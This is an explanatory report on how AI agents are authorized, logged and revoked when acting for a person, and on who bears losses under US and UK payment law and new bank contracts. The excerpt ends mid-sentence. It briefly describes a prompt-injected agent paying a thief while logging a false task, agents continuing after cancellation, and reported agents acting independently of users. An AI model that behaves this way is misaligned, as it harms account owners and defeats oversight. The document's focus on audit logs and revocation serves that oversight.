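Hiding the password from the agent prevents the agent from leaking it, but the website still receives an ordinary login by the owner. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports on a product for Anthropic's Claude that the password manager 1Password described in July 2026. The user approves each login with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the AI model.

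South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. One identifies the father, as in a normal login. Another describes the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The father signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for him. It has an expiry time, or an address where a service can check whether he has withdrawn it, and it can include an address for sending log records. His signature lets the bank check that he agreed without relying on the supplier's claim.

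### What existed by late 2026

The "act" field is part of a published standard, but whoever issues the token decides whether to include it. Microsoft includes it in Entra when an agent works for a signed-in user, with the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. Okta, another company that manages workplace logins, released a product for agents in April 2026. The product is meant to issue a short-lived token for each task, according to the Japanese news report *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか* from ITmedia.

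A service can receive both the user's and the agent's identities but apply its access rules to only one of them. Microsoft lets employers write rules about who may sign in and under what conditions. When an agent works on a user's behalf, those rules apply to the user, according to entradiff, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A rule that selects the agent's own identity doesn't apply. An employer that wrote such a rule to block an agent might find that the agent can still act on behalf of staff.

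Standards written specifically for agents were still drafts. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that users approve a named agent and that the agent prove its identity before receiving a token. Their draft expired in February 2026. In April, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observed that no specification sets out a consistent way to use the existing "act" field. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes employees of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, would rather apply existing standards to agents than invent new ones, as they write in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Most people who have advised the US standards agency NIST seem to agree, judging by a NIST official's remarks in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

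NIST published ten principles for agent identity on October 27. They call for agents to have identities distinct from their users', revocable access, and records that the agents can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

In November, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed what government services can check before they let an agent act. She rated their ability to identify the person approving an action as strong and their ability to tell whom the agent represents as partial. The ability to check that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built", Biometric Update reported in *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

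### One payment, two log entries

Suppose the bank receives an order to pay the father's $94 electricity bill. The table shows what the bank might log if the neighbour gave the order and what it should log if the agent did.

| Field | Neighbour | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 11:52 | December 1, 2026, 11:52 |
| Account owner | The father | The father |
| Acted by | The neighbour, under her own login | The bills agent, under its own login |
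| Action | Paid $94 to the electricity company | Paid $94 to the electricity company |
| Limit applied | Existing payees, $300 per payment | Listed companies, $120 per payment, $200 per month ($106 left) |
| Access granted by | The father | The daughter, under her power of attorney |
| Provider | – | The company that supplies the agent |
| Software | – | Agent version 4.2, with the name of the AI model |
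| Task | – | Pay the December electricity bill |
| Relied on | – | Bill received November 28, reference 2231 |
| Approval | – | Within standing limits, so nobody approved this payment individually |

South suggests fields for the agent's provider, model and version. If an agent pays a bill twice because of a software fault, other customers' agents probably have the same fault, and the bank needs to know which company to call and which agents to suspend. The version can show that a problem began after an update, but it won't let an investigator replay the mistake exactly because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same AI model can respond differently to the same input.

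The record should include the task the agent was given. A payment to a roofing firm would then stand out if the task was to pay an electricity bill. A neighbour paying the bill on someone's behalf could explain afterwards what she had been trying to do, but an agent's later explanation may not match what actually led to the payment.

The father needs to know whether he approved a particular payment or the agent decided that it fell within his instructions, and a log entry that reads only "approved" wouldn't show which. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, keeps separate signed records of the user's instruction (the Intent Mandate) and the approval of a specific purchase (the Cart Mandate). The user normally signs both, but the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly.

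The "sub" and "act" fields leave out the daughter, who set up the agent and granted its access. Eichholtzer recommends that every grant identify the person represented, the person who gave the authority and whoever is acting. It should also state what the actor may do, how long the grant lasts and whether the actor can delegate further.

The bank knows the time, amount and payee directly, but it relies on the agent or its supplier for the task and software version. An agent that has followed a prompt injection might pay a thief and enter "electricity bill" as the task. The log should therefore separate information the bank has checked from information it has only received.

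*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes standard token fields for the task, the limits, the chain of delegation and the need for human oversight. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) leaves audit record storage out of its proposed standard. Without a common format, the daughter could have trouble matching the bank's log with the mail provider's.

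### Who can read the log?

The father should be able to open the log himself, unlike the executive, whose Exchange records only an administrator can search. The logs Microsoft has adapted for agents are also for administrators. Someone with at least the Reports Reader role can filter Entra's sign-in records to find agents, but Microsoft says one agent's sign-ins may appear across four types of log.

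The number of entries is a problem even for a reader with full access. An agent that takes one action a minute produces 43,200 entries in 30 days. Most might be checks for new mail, which would make three payments among them hard to find. The bank could show the father one line for each task and keep the detailed entries in case of a dispute.

A detailed log also reveals a lot about the father. If the agent uses the same identifier at the bank, the pharmacy and the heart clinic, anyone who combines their logs can follow his illness and his spending. The company that handles the agent's sign-ins could do this on its own, a risk South and colleagues acknowledge in their design. They suggest giving the agent a different identifier at each service, though this adds complexity and would probably make it harder to trace a faulty agent from one service to the next.

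South also discusses cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it may see medical data without revealing its identity, but finds them hard to combine with existing standards and regulation. A simpler precaution is to record less, as the entry above does by giving the bill's reference number instead of a copy. If the bill were for a heart scan, the task could be "pay bill 2231", and the bank would learn nothing about his health beyond what the payee's name suggests.

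### What has to happen after the owner says stop

Suppose the father decides to stop using the agent on a Tuesday afternoon. Fully ending its access takes four steps:

1. He makes the request, and the bank stops issuing new tokens to the agent.
2. The bank and any connected services end the agent's open sessions and reject tokens it already holds.
3. People who have dealt with the agent learn that it no longer acts for him.
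4. Someone removes what the agent has left behind.

He should be able to make the request at the bank, because telling the agent to stop may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that two common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request for cooperation. A reply confirming the cancellation doesn't prove that all the work has stopped.

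Tokens are harder to revoke than a login. An agent can exchange one token for another that works at a different service, and the standard doesn't link the two. Revoking the original may therefore leave the new one working, unless the companies have built a way to share revocations. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one service notify others of a revocation almost immediately. Services can also look up a token's current status, and IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* includes a draft for publishing lists they can check.

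South distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from deleting its identity. If the bank cancels the agent's tokens but keeps its registration, an attacker might later reactivate the agent. Similarly, old Gmail grants return when an administrator turns delegation back on.

### People who were never told

The father once told his plumber, "My assistant software arranges repairs for me." On Tuesday he stops the agent. On Wednesday the plumber opens an email the agent had queued earlier, ordering a $400 repair, and does the work.

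The agent no longer had actual authority, but it could still have apparent authority, because nobody had told the plumber about the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents, so revocation doesn't release the owner from his obligations to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. However, South and colleagues think it remains uncertain how the law of agency will adapt to software.

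The bank can refuse the agent's next payment, but the plumber has no way to check whether the agent still has access. The mail provider's log would list everyone the agent had written to, so the father or his daughter could send them all a short notice. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends recording when the owner revoked access, when the news reached each party and what they refused afterwards. These records show how long an outsider could still have relied on the agent.

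### What the agent leaves behind

Some of the agent's work can carry on without it:

| Left behind | Why it continues | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that forwards mail | It belongs to the mailbox, not to the agent's session | Delete the rule |
| A payment scheduled for Friday | The bank accepted it while the agent still had access | Check the grant again on Friday, before paying |
| Copies of bank statements | The agent's supplier has them on its own computers | Ask the supplier to delete them |
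| A second agent doing part of the job | It has its own token | Revoke that token too |

The copies are the worst of these, because no change at the bank can retrieve them and the father can't easily confirm that the supplier has deleted them. Zhou and Zhang similarly note that a stored result can outlast an agent's access to the source.

Zhu and Wang tested whether an action that an agent has already scheduled still runs after the agent's owner withdraws permission. In two runs they only cancelled the task, and in one they only withdrew the permission centrally. The action went ahead in all three. It failed in two other runs, where the service carrying out the action also refused anything that depended on the old permission. The service kept refusing after a restart and when an outdated process tried again. These tests used no real providers, so they support the design but don't show how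 often leftover actions cause trouble in practice.

They also argue that a system should report that access has ended, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown. If the mail provider doesn't answer, the father should see "unknown". A system that treated a missing reply as success might report that access had ended while the agent was still forwarding his mail.

### What a delay costs

The number of extra actions is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. For an agent that sends one message a minute:

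| Time until access ends | Extra messages |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 |
| 24 hours | 1,440 |

A neighbour who writes three emails a day would probably send none during a one-hour delay.

None of the services discussed here seems to publish a measured time for cutting off an AI agent. The closest documented figure is for human tax representatives, who lose access immediately when they withdraw through their IRS accounts. Jones and colleagues use tokens that last 60 seconds and one hour as examples in their standard. If a service never checked whether the father had withdrawn a token, the agent could send up to one more message with the 60-second token, or up to 60 with the one-hour token. ITmedia reports that a standard Okta supports would immediately cut off an employee's agents if someone took over the employee's account, but the article gives no measurements.

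South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential as well as how long the credential lasts. If *r* is the number of messages per minute, *t* the delay in minutes and *n* the number of uses left, then:

*extra messages ≤ the smaller of r × t and n*

If the credential had 20 uses left, the agent could send at most 20 messages during an hour's delay instead of 60. The limit would still apply if the revocation never arrived, as long as the agent couldn't get a new credential.

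### Withdrawing access along a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its job to other agents. Suppose the father has a bills agent and a tax agent. Both send documents to a reading agent, which sends anything in a foreign language to a translation agent.

A token can list this whole chain by nesting "act" fields, with the current agent outermost. But under the standard, a service may consider only the owner and the current agent when it decides whether to allow a request, so the earlier agents are listed only for information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain, and proposes some.

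When the father cancels the bills agent, the reading and translation agents should keep working on his taxes. A system that cuts off everything below the bills agent would stop them both. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite mistake can occur if only the bills agent uses the other two and a different company runs the translation agent. The company that runs the bills agent might cut off its own agents but miss the translation agent, which would keep its access.

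Their rule covers both cases. Treat the owner and agents as points on a map, *G*, and each delegation as an arrow. If *e* is the arrow the owner withdraws, the agents that should lose access are:

*reach(G) \ reach(G without e)*

Here *reach* means every agent you can get to by following arrows from the owner, and the backslash means "except". An agent therefore loses access only if every route to it used the withdrawn arrow. Cancelling the bills agent leaves a route to the reading agent through the tax agent, so the reading agent keeps its access.

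The rule has to treat simultaneous cancellations together. If the father cancels the bills and tax agents at the same moment, all four agents should stop. A system that checked each cancellation separately against the original map would find another route to the reading agent both times, so it would leave the reading agent and the translator running.

Liu and colleagues used a common framework for building agents to run 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. Agents shared a helper in 13 of those combinations. Their method kept the shared helper's access in all 320 cases where it still had another valid route. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation would have stopped the helper every time. However, the method assumes that one valid route is enough, so it wouldn't suit a family that requires two attorneys to agree. It also determines who should lose access but doesn't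 notify them.

Keeping the reading agent creates another problem, because it might use its permission for taxes to finish a job it had started for the bills agent. Zhu and Wang would let a shared agent continue only after the system had explicitly moved its work to a permission that remains valid in its own right.

Notice of a revocation is difficult to deliver because some tokens let an agent create a copy with fewer permissions for a helper without contacting the service that issued the original. This is quick, but South finds no clear way to revoke all the copies at once. One alternative makes each helper's access depend on regular signals from the agent above it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design of this kind, in which the credentials stop working soon after the signals stop. If the signals were due every five minutes, a helper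 sending one message a minute could send about five more before losing access.

Companies have begun to sell tools for managing these chains. Help Net Security's *Keycard helps developers secure autonomous AI agents with scoped access* (2026) reports Keycard's claims that its product narrows the permissions at each step and that every token is traceable, revocable and expires with the session, but it reports no tests of those claims. The father's three regular bills don't need a chain of agents, so his bank would do better to keep the ban on passing access to other software, because then it has only one agent to cut off.

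## Who bears the loss when a delegate exceeds its authority?

A log can show that the neighbour, or an AI agent, sent $1,800 of the father's money to a roofing firm. Who loses the money depends on the payment method, how the delegate got access and when the father told the bank. The father will usually bear the whole loss if the money left a US bank account and he had given the neighbour his password. No clear rule yet covers AI agents, and in autumn 2026 several large banks changed their contracts to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

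### Bank transfers made with a shared password

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it. The roofing payment seems to qualify, because the father had allowed the neighbour to pay only his electricity bill and he got no benefit from the payment, as his roof was never repaired.

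However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. The exclusion lasts until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An official comment covers the neighbour's case almost exactly. If a customer gives an access device and some authority to a person such as a relative or co-worker, and that person exceeds the authority, the customer is "fully liable" for the transfers until he notifies the bank.

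Suppose the following happens in November 2026:

- **Monday, November 2.** The father gives the neighbour his username and password and asks her to pay the electricity bill.
- **Tuesday, November 3.** She pays the $94 bill.
- **Thursday, November 5.** She sends $1,800 to a roofing firm that does no work for him.
- **Monday, November 9.** He phones the bank to say that she may no longer use his account.
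- **Tuesday, November 10.** She sends the firm another $600.

The father loses the $1,800 and the bank loses the $600. He can still claim the $1,800 from the neighbour, who broke her duty to him, but he has to pursue her himself.

The father would lose much less if a burglar stole the card with the password on it. A customer who reports a theft within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. A customer who takes longer normally loses at most $500. The table assumes that the father phones the bank on November 9 in every case.

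| Who sent the $1,800 on November 5 | Father's loss | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour, with the password he gave her | $1,800 | $0 |
| A burglar, if he noticed the theft on November 2 | $500 | $1,300 |
| A burglar, if he noticed the theft on November 6 | $50 | $1,750 |

The $500 figure applies only if the bank can show that an earlier call would have prevented the payment. The father also has a deadline to report the theft, 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer. If he misses it, he can lose any amount the thief takes between the deadline and his report.

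The bank can't increase a customer's share of the loss on the grounds of carelessness, such as writing his PIN on his debit card. He therefore risks less by leaving his password where a burglar might find it than by giving it to someone he trusts.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Implied authority covers what naturally goes with the task, so if the father asks the neighbour to order a kettle, she can presumably pay for delivery too.

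Courts often decide these disputes on apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), Towers had leased a jet and let the chief pilot use its card to buy fuel for its executives' flights. He also charged about $89,000 in fuel for charter flights, although another company had agreed to pay for it. A federal appeals court held that Towers owed the money. By letting the pilot use the card, Towers had given fuel sellers good reason to think he was allowed to buy fuel with it, and they could not have known about the private limit.

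The same court went further in *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), where an employee had obtained a company card by deceit. It held that the employer's failure to examine the card statements could give the employee apparent authority for later charges. A cardholder who lets an AI agent shop and never checks the statements could face a similar argument.

When a trusted helper overspends, the account owner usually bears the loss, whether the helper used a credit card or a bank transfer. An official comment to Regulation Z, like the one to Regulation E, makes the cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given. Card agreements, such as Citibank's, also make the owner pay for an authorized user's purchases.

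Visa, Mastercard and other card networks have voluntarily cut cardholders' liability for unauthorized charges to zero, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks. That protects the father from thieves, but not from a neighbour whose purchases count as authorized.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a company or government agency, and an AI agent is neither. This causes a problem for both the customer and the bank, because a transfer is unauthorized only if "a person other than the consumer" starts it, and the exclusion applies only if the customer gave the access device to "a person".

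One possible reading is that the agent is the father's tool, so he made the payment himself. Commentary in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency supports this. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats a malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user expected it. On this reading, an agent that misread a bill and paid $940 instead of $94 would be like the father mistyping the amount, and the payment would fall outside the definition of an unauthorized transfer.

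The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, takes a similar approach. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such a program as a tool of whoever employs it. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. The father can therefore owe a shop for a kettle that his agent ordered from the shop's computer.

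The Act doesn't specify whether the father or his bank bears the loss when the agent pays the wrong person. Its rule for undoing some mistakes protects an individual who errs while dealing with someone else's program, such as by ordering 11 kettles instead of one. It doesn't clearly protect the father from his own program's mistake.

On another reading, the exclusion would apply to the company behind the agent, as it does to the neighbour, if the company runs the agent on its own computers. A company is a person under Regulation E, and the father has arguably given it his password. The Consumer Bankers Association broadly takes this view, warning that the usual limit on a customer's losses may not apply when he gives his payment details to another person who makes transactions he didn't intend. It doesn't claim the law is settled, and the banks it represents would benefit from this reading.

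Under either reading, the father pays for a mistake the agent makes before he contacts the bank. The readings differ on who bears later losses. If the supplier counts as the person he gave access to, his call to the bank ends the exclusion, and the bank bears those losses. If the agent is only a tool, the bank could argue that the agent's payments are still his own.

The father has a stronger case if a criminal hijacks the agent by prompt injection. He never gave the criminal his password, and the criminal is clearly a person other than him. Regulation E's commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the customer by fraud. But the criminal may never have held the password, and the bank could reply that the order came from an agent to which the father had willingly given the password.

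Lawyers haven't agreed on whether to treat AI agents as tools or, as *Law at the Speed of AI* does, more like human helpers. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reported that financial services attorneys expected agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. US officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize payments made by agents and who is liable, according to *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (The Paypers, 2026).

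### What the banks put in their contracts

While that remained unclear, banks wrote their own answers. These are the main changes from autumn 2026:

| Bank | Date | Position on outside AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | In effect November 24, 2026 | The bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own |
| Chase | Reported change October 27, 2026; one source gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date | A customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does |
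| Citi | Updated in the week of November 16, 2026 | The customer is responsible for what the agent does |
| PNC | Updated in the same week as Citi | The bank doesn't accept responsibility for the agent's actions |

Wells Fargo has published the most detail. The bank tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Under the new Section 15, customers' use of agents is "at your own risk" and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor the agents, according to the National Law Review (2026).

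The Swedish business site Realtid reports in *Bankerna* that customers are also responsible when an agent exceeds the authority they gave it. They must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request. They remain liable until they tell the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said the bank can't always see when customers give or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems.

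Much of this resembles what Wells Fargo already required of customers with human delegates. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) gave a delegate her own username and password, with permission either to view an account or to make transactions as well. It treated all her transactions as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer withdrew the delegate's authority and the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act. The requirement to keep proof appears to be new. American Banker, the trade paper that first reported it, said Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof.

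JPMorgan Chase could treat an AI agent's access as unauthorized but its payment as authorized. The bank's *Terms of Use*, which cover its websites, list AI agents designed to get around its restrictions as a form of unauthorized entry. Yet under its updated Digital Services Agreement, the bank relies on an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them, according to the National Law Review. Realtid reports that the customer also bears all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended. The two sources give different dates for the update, possibly because one refers to when Chase published it and the other to when it takes effect.

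A Citi spokesperson said that customers who grant access to outside agents "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents", according to TechRadar. Citi's terms reportedly also leave the customer with the loss if a criminal hacks the agent or the agent leaks the customer's login. The terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, so a customer could face different terms for the same mistake depending on who supplied the software.

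Banks used similar language before AI agents became common. A clause in Law Insider, a contract database, calls any outside service that holds a customer's login, such as one for downloading account data, "your agent (not ours)" and makes the customer responsible for its transactions. Shops have begun to adopt the same approach. Target now classes purchases by a customer's AI agent as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

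### What a contract can't remove

Consumer Compliance Outlook says a bank can't use a contract to make a customer pay more for an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. The bank also can't have the customer waive rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, including the right to sue. If the contract or state law sets a lower limit, the lower limit applies. Federal law similarly prevents a card issuer from raising the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use.

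These protections apply only to unauthorized transfers, so they may not help with an ordinary mistake by the agent. If the law already leaves the father with that loss, the bank's clause only confirms it. A clause that defines all of an agent's payments as authorized might still fail if a court decided that some of them met the federal definition of unauthorized.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked in American Banker what would happen if a customer could prove he had ordered an agent to stop but it carried on anyway. It seems doubtful that he would need that proof under Regulation E. The exclusion for transfers by someone to whom the customer gave an access device ends when the customer notifies the bank that the person is no longer authorized. He doesn't have to prove that he also told that person. If a customer phones the bank on Monday and the agent pays someone on Tuesday,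 a missing confirmation from the agent's supplier probably shouldn't make him liable. The bank's best answer would be that the agent is the customer's tool rather than another person.

The rules on lost and stolen access devices are generous about notice:

- The customer can give it in person, by phone or in writing.
- It counts once he has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message.
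- Someone else can give it for him, though the bank may ask for documents showing that she acts on his behalf.
- The bank has to allow extra time if he couldn't report a problem because of, for example, a stay in hospital.

So the daughter could report a theft while her father was ill. The rule also protects him better than the rule on revoking a power of attorney, under which telling one clerk may not be enough.

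Citi's reported clause on hacking may conflict with Regulation E as well. If a thief steals the father's password from the agent's supplier, the father never gave the thief access. The ordinary limits on his liability would seem to apply, and a contract couldn't raise them. Citi might argue that he accepted this risk by sharing the password, but a bank can't increase a customer's liability for carelessness under the regulation.

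Courts may not rule on these questions for some time. Under Wells Fargo's May agreement, most disputes go to binding arbitration and customers give up class actions. A customer who has lost $1,800 may have little reason to pursue a claim alone, and an arbitrator's decision wouldn't bind a court in the next case.

### American Express's promise to cover mistakes

American Express plans to take on some of the losses that Wells Fargo and Citi leave with customers. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover cardholders for charges caused by an AI agent's error. The protection still wasn't in force that October, and American Express hadn't released the full terms.

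Under the conditions announced so far, a claim will qualify only if American Express has registered the agent, the cardholder authorized the purchase, and the agent sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instruction. The cardholder must also be an "eligible" customer, a term the company hasn't yet explained. According to ABC Money, the cardholder must first start a return with the shop, where that is possible. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

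Suppose the father asks a registered agent to buy a particular kettle for up to $60, and it buys a $55 toaster instead. He tries to return the toaster, but the shop refuses. American Express can compare the purchase with his recorded instruction, and the promise seems meant for this kind of error. If he had asked for "a really nice kettle" and disliked the one that arrived, he would probably have no claim.

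The protection wouldn't help with the roofing payment, which came from his bank account. It covers a fairly easy part of the problem, because the company can check the instruction and the customer can often return the goods. But it would let the father get his money back without a court first deciding whether the agent was a person or a tool.

The Consumer Bankers Association doesn't expect Congress or regulators to act soon, so it also suggests private rules that would bind banks, shops and the companies that build agents. It warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through newer systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. If the father's agent did this to save $2 on a kettle, he might have no one to ask for a refund.

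### How the UK rules differ

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used a stolen card or login, the customer bears at most £35 of the loss, or €50 under the EU directive that the regulations implemented.

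However, a British customer can lose this protection if he fails, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep his login details safe. Under the US rule on bank transfers, even serious carelessness makes no difference. If the father were in Britain and gave his password to an AI agent, his bank could argue that he had deliberately broken the terms of his account.

Britain and the EU also license companies to start payments from a customer's bank account with his consent. If he says that a payment made through one of these companies was unauthorized, his bank has to refund him under the usual rules, and if the company was responsible, it has to compensate the bank. An AI supplier with such a licence could therefore bear the loss when its system sent a payment the father hadn't approved, and he would get his refund from the bank instead of having to pursue the supplier.

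Even then, the bank and the supplier could disagree about what he had approved. Laurence Booth of Trust Payments told ABC Money that the UK's payment and dispute rules largely assume that a person makes and authorizes the purchase. If the father tells an agent to spend up to £200 a month on bills, those rules don't make clear whether he has consented to each payment within that budget, including one to the wrong company.

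## Why do services rarely extend delegation to agents?

In the same weeks that banks were making customers responsible for their agents, several also blocked outside agents from customers' accounts. None offered agents their own login with permission to pay bills. The banks mainly cited security, but they would also lose money if agents moved customers' savings to accounts with better rates. Services also have more mundane reasons, such as sign-up forms designed for people and the lack of a standard way to recognize an agent.

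### What the banks blocked

Meta introduced Muse, an AI agent for consumers, in early September 2026. It can browse websites, fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money* reported that it has had more than 10 million downloads.

On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" in. A spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank doesn't allow third parties to log in with customers' credentials. Several other firms restricted agents that month, but their policies differ and so does the evidence for them:

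| Firm | Position on outside AI agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May read some data through approved connections, but can't log in, send money or pay bills | Confirmed by the chief executive and a spokeswoman |
| Charles Schwab | Can't log in for a client | Confirmed by the chief executive |
| Citi | Can't log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Confirmed in a company statement |
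| Bank of America | Restricted, with a person to authorize money leaving an account | Restriction reported by the press; the chief executive described the human check |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked from its platforms | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's risk | Published contract terms |

The National Law Review counts four firms that chose a "hard block", but its own table shows only three: JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citi.

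On October 22, the news site Axios reported that some agents had phoned bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. The same day, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, by Nair, Basil and colleagues for Reuters, reported that two unnamed people had confirmed the blocks. The claims about independent behaviour came only from Axios and its unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or losses.

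A bank may also think an agent is exceeding its instructions when it is following them. For example, if the father told an agent to "sort out the problem with my card", the agent might reasonably phone the call centre. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* reported that banks struggle to tell the difference.

### Security and fraud

The case against shared passwords is strong. An agent that can log in as the father has passed the checks meant to prove he is present. The National Law Review lists other dangers, including criminals' software that poses as a well-known agent, and fraud rings that use agents to make purchases and refunds on a large scale. Mistakes can also be permanent. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some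 Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

So far the banks have shown little evidence of harm. Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion for its clients, blocks the major agents only 10 to 20 times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. That figure doesn't suggest heavy agent traffic, though it leaves out any agent Schwab failed to detect, and a single hijacked agent with a full login could empty an account.

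Security concerns explain why a bank would refuse to let an agent log in with a customer's password, but they don't explain as well why the bank offers no separate login for agents. The bank could limit that login to approved payees and a monthly cap, which would prevent a confused agent or a criminal from sending $1,800 to a roofing firm.

The banks seem to object to agents they can't control rather than to all AI. Pan (2026) reports in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his concern was outside agents working in Schwab's systems without its controls. Schwab has its own assistant, Charley, which can carry out some administrative tasks for clients.

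### The cost of a rarely used feature

A bank that gave agents their own logins would have to build and support the permission system. The National Law Review advises banks to prepare call scripts so that when a customer withdraws an agent's access, staff record the agent's name and supplier. It also suggests that banks be ready to change login details and reset registered devices on request. In a related dispute about sharing account data, banks have argued that secure connections are expensive to maintain, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026). None of the banks in the autumn dispute has published an estimate of what an agent login would cost.

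Demand for delegation to agents is uncertain. Few patients register even a human helper when their hospital makes it possible. According to Nair and colleagues, Wurster said in October that Schwab blocks few agents, and he attributed this to people not using them that way for their finances. But PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of what it calls "AI power users" rely mainly on AI to handle their money. Power users aren't typical customers, though, and many may only ask AI for advice.

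Cost probably explains much of why small banks don't offer delegated access to agents, and why even large banks had nothing ready when Muse arrived. It is a less convincing reason for JPMorgan Chase's continued refusal. In the weeks before the dispute, the bank began testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). A bank with the money to build this tool could presumably also afford to build a login limited to paying three bills.

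### Sign-up forms made for people

An AI agent can't meet some sign-up requirements, such as giving American Express a date of birth or qualifying as a taxpayer's representative at the IRS. But no bank in this dispute has cited its sign-up process as a reason for keeping agents out, and a service can create a separate process for agents, as American Express plans to do.

A passport lets a bank identify a human delegate, such as a neighbour, whom it can find later and perhaps sue. Deciding what to check for an agent is harder. The bank would need to identify the agent's supplier, establish which customer it acts for and confirm that the software hasn't been replaced. Singapore's financial regulator plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol for this purpose. The regulator's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has meanwhile urged people not to give agents their financial account details, The Business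 Times reports.

### No common way to recognize an agent

Businesses have no standard way to know that they are dealing with an agent or what the customer approved, according to Sierra, which makes customer service AI. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic.

Meta and Sierra proposed a solution in October 2026 called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how it would work:

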